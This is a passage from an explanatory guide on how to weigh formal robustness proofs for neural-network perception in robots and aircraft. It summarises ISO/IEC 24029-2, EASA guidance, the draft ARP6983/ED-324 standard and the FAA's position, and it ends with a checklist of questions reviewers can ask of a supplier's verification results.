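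A proof says less about a robot's reliability when it rules out only a tiny class of failures. For example, a proof that covers brightness changes of one or two grey levels, or camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, may be valid without ruling out any failure the robot is likely to have. Reviewers should compare the perturbation set with measurements from the robot's surroundings before giving the proof much weight.

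### What standards and regulators ask for

No standard yet defines "verified" for learned perception. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, comes closest. It follows the usual steps of defining a model, stating a requirement and applying a formal method. It covers four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance (which inputs influence the output most) and reachability. It also covers the use of formal methods from design to operation.

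The standard provides a methodology, so a supplier who cites it still has to state the property, domain and tolerance. It covers neural networks, so the gate, data association and Kalman filter need a separate argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, in March 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants must test performance on independent data that reflects operating conditions, show robustness to small disturbances and adverse situations, and provide a quantified limit on how well the network generalises to new data. A local robustness proof can support the requirement for small disturbances, but it does not provide the limit on generalisation.

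According to the concept paper, the system should also monitor its inputs during operation, indicate how confident it is in its output, and check whether outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. The Kalman filter's covariance would be a poor confidence indicator under attack.

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for several of the concept paper's objectives. The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, which is a much easier case than a camera network in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several approaches still being explored as accepted evidence.

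The rules are still changing. EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the conference paper mentions only the first. The next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

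SAE International, a standards organisation for the vehicle and aerospace industries, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing **ARP6983 / ED-324**, a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026. The web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so a supplier cannot yet claim to comply with the final standard.

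The draft mainly regulates the development process, covering requirements, data management, training, verification and integration. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers must preserve the trained model's performance when they implement the model on the aircraft. Their success can only be assessed in the integrated system.

The first issue of SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. Aviation assigns safety levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first issue goes no higher than level C, so it would not apply to a vision system whose failure could directly cause a crash.

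The first issue also excludes information security, which would normally cover attackers who manipulate images. A proof of robustness against such attackers therefore addresses a risk left to other guidance. Sensor failures are treated as random hardware faults in the usual way, separately from the evidence for the network.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved evidence case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that the draft emphasizes process over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input does. A certified bound on the network's output is direct evidence of sensitivity, provided it applies to the deployed program.

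### Questions for any result

| Question | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Who or what decided the correct output? | The reference is the network's own answer for the original image |
| How did the supplier choose the images, poses or tracks? | The selection removed difficult cases |
| How large is the perturbation set in physical units? | Nobody compared it with measured noise, lighting or movement |
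| How many cases were violated or unknown? | The supplier reports only the proofs |
| Does each limit come from a proof, a sample or an attack? | An attack that might have missed smaller changes serves as a lower limit |
| Which program, precision and hardware does the proof cover? | Developers converted the network after verifying it |
| Where does the model begin and end? | It assumes aligned images, exact time stamps or a fixed camera path |
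| What happens when an assumption fails during operation? | No monitor checks it, or an alarm has no planned response |
| Did anyone replay the counterexamples on the finished robot? | They exist only in the verifier's model |
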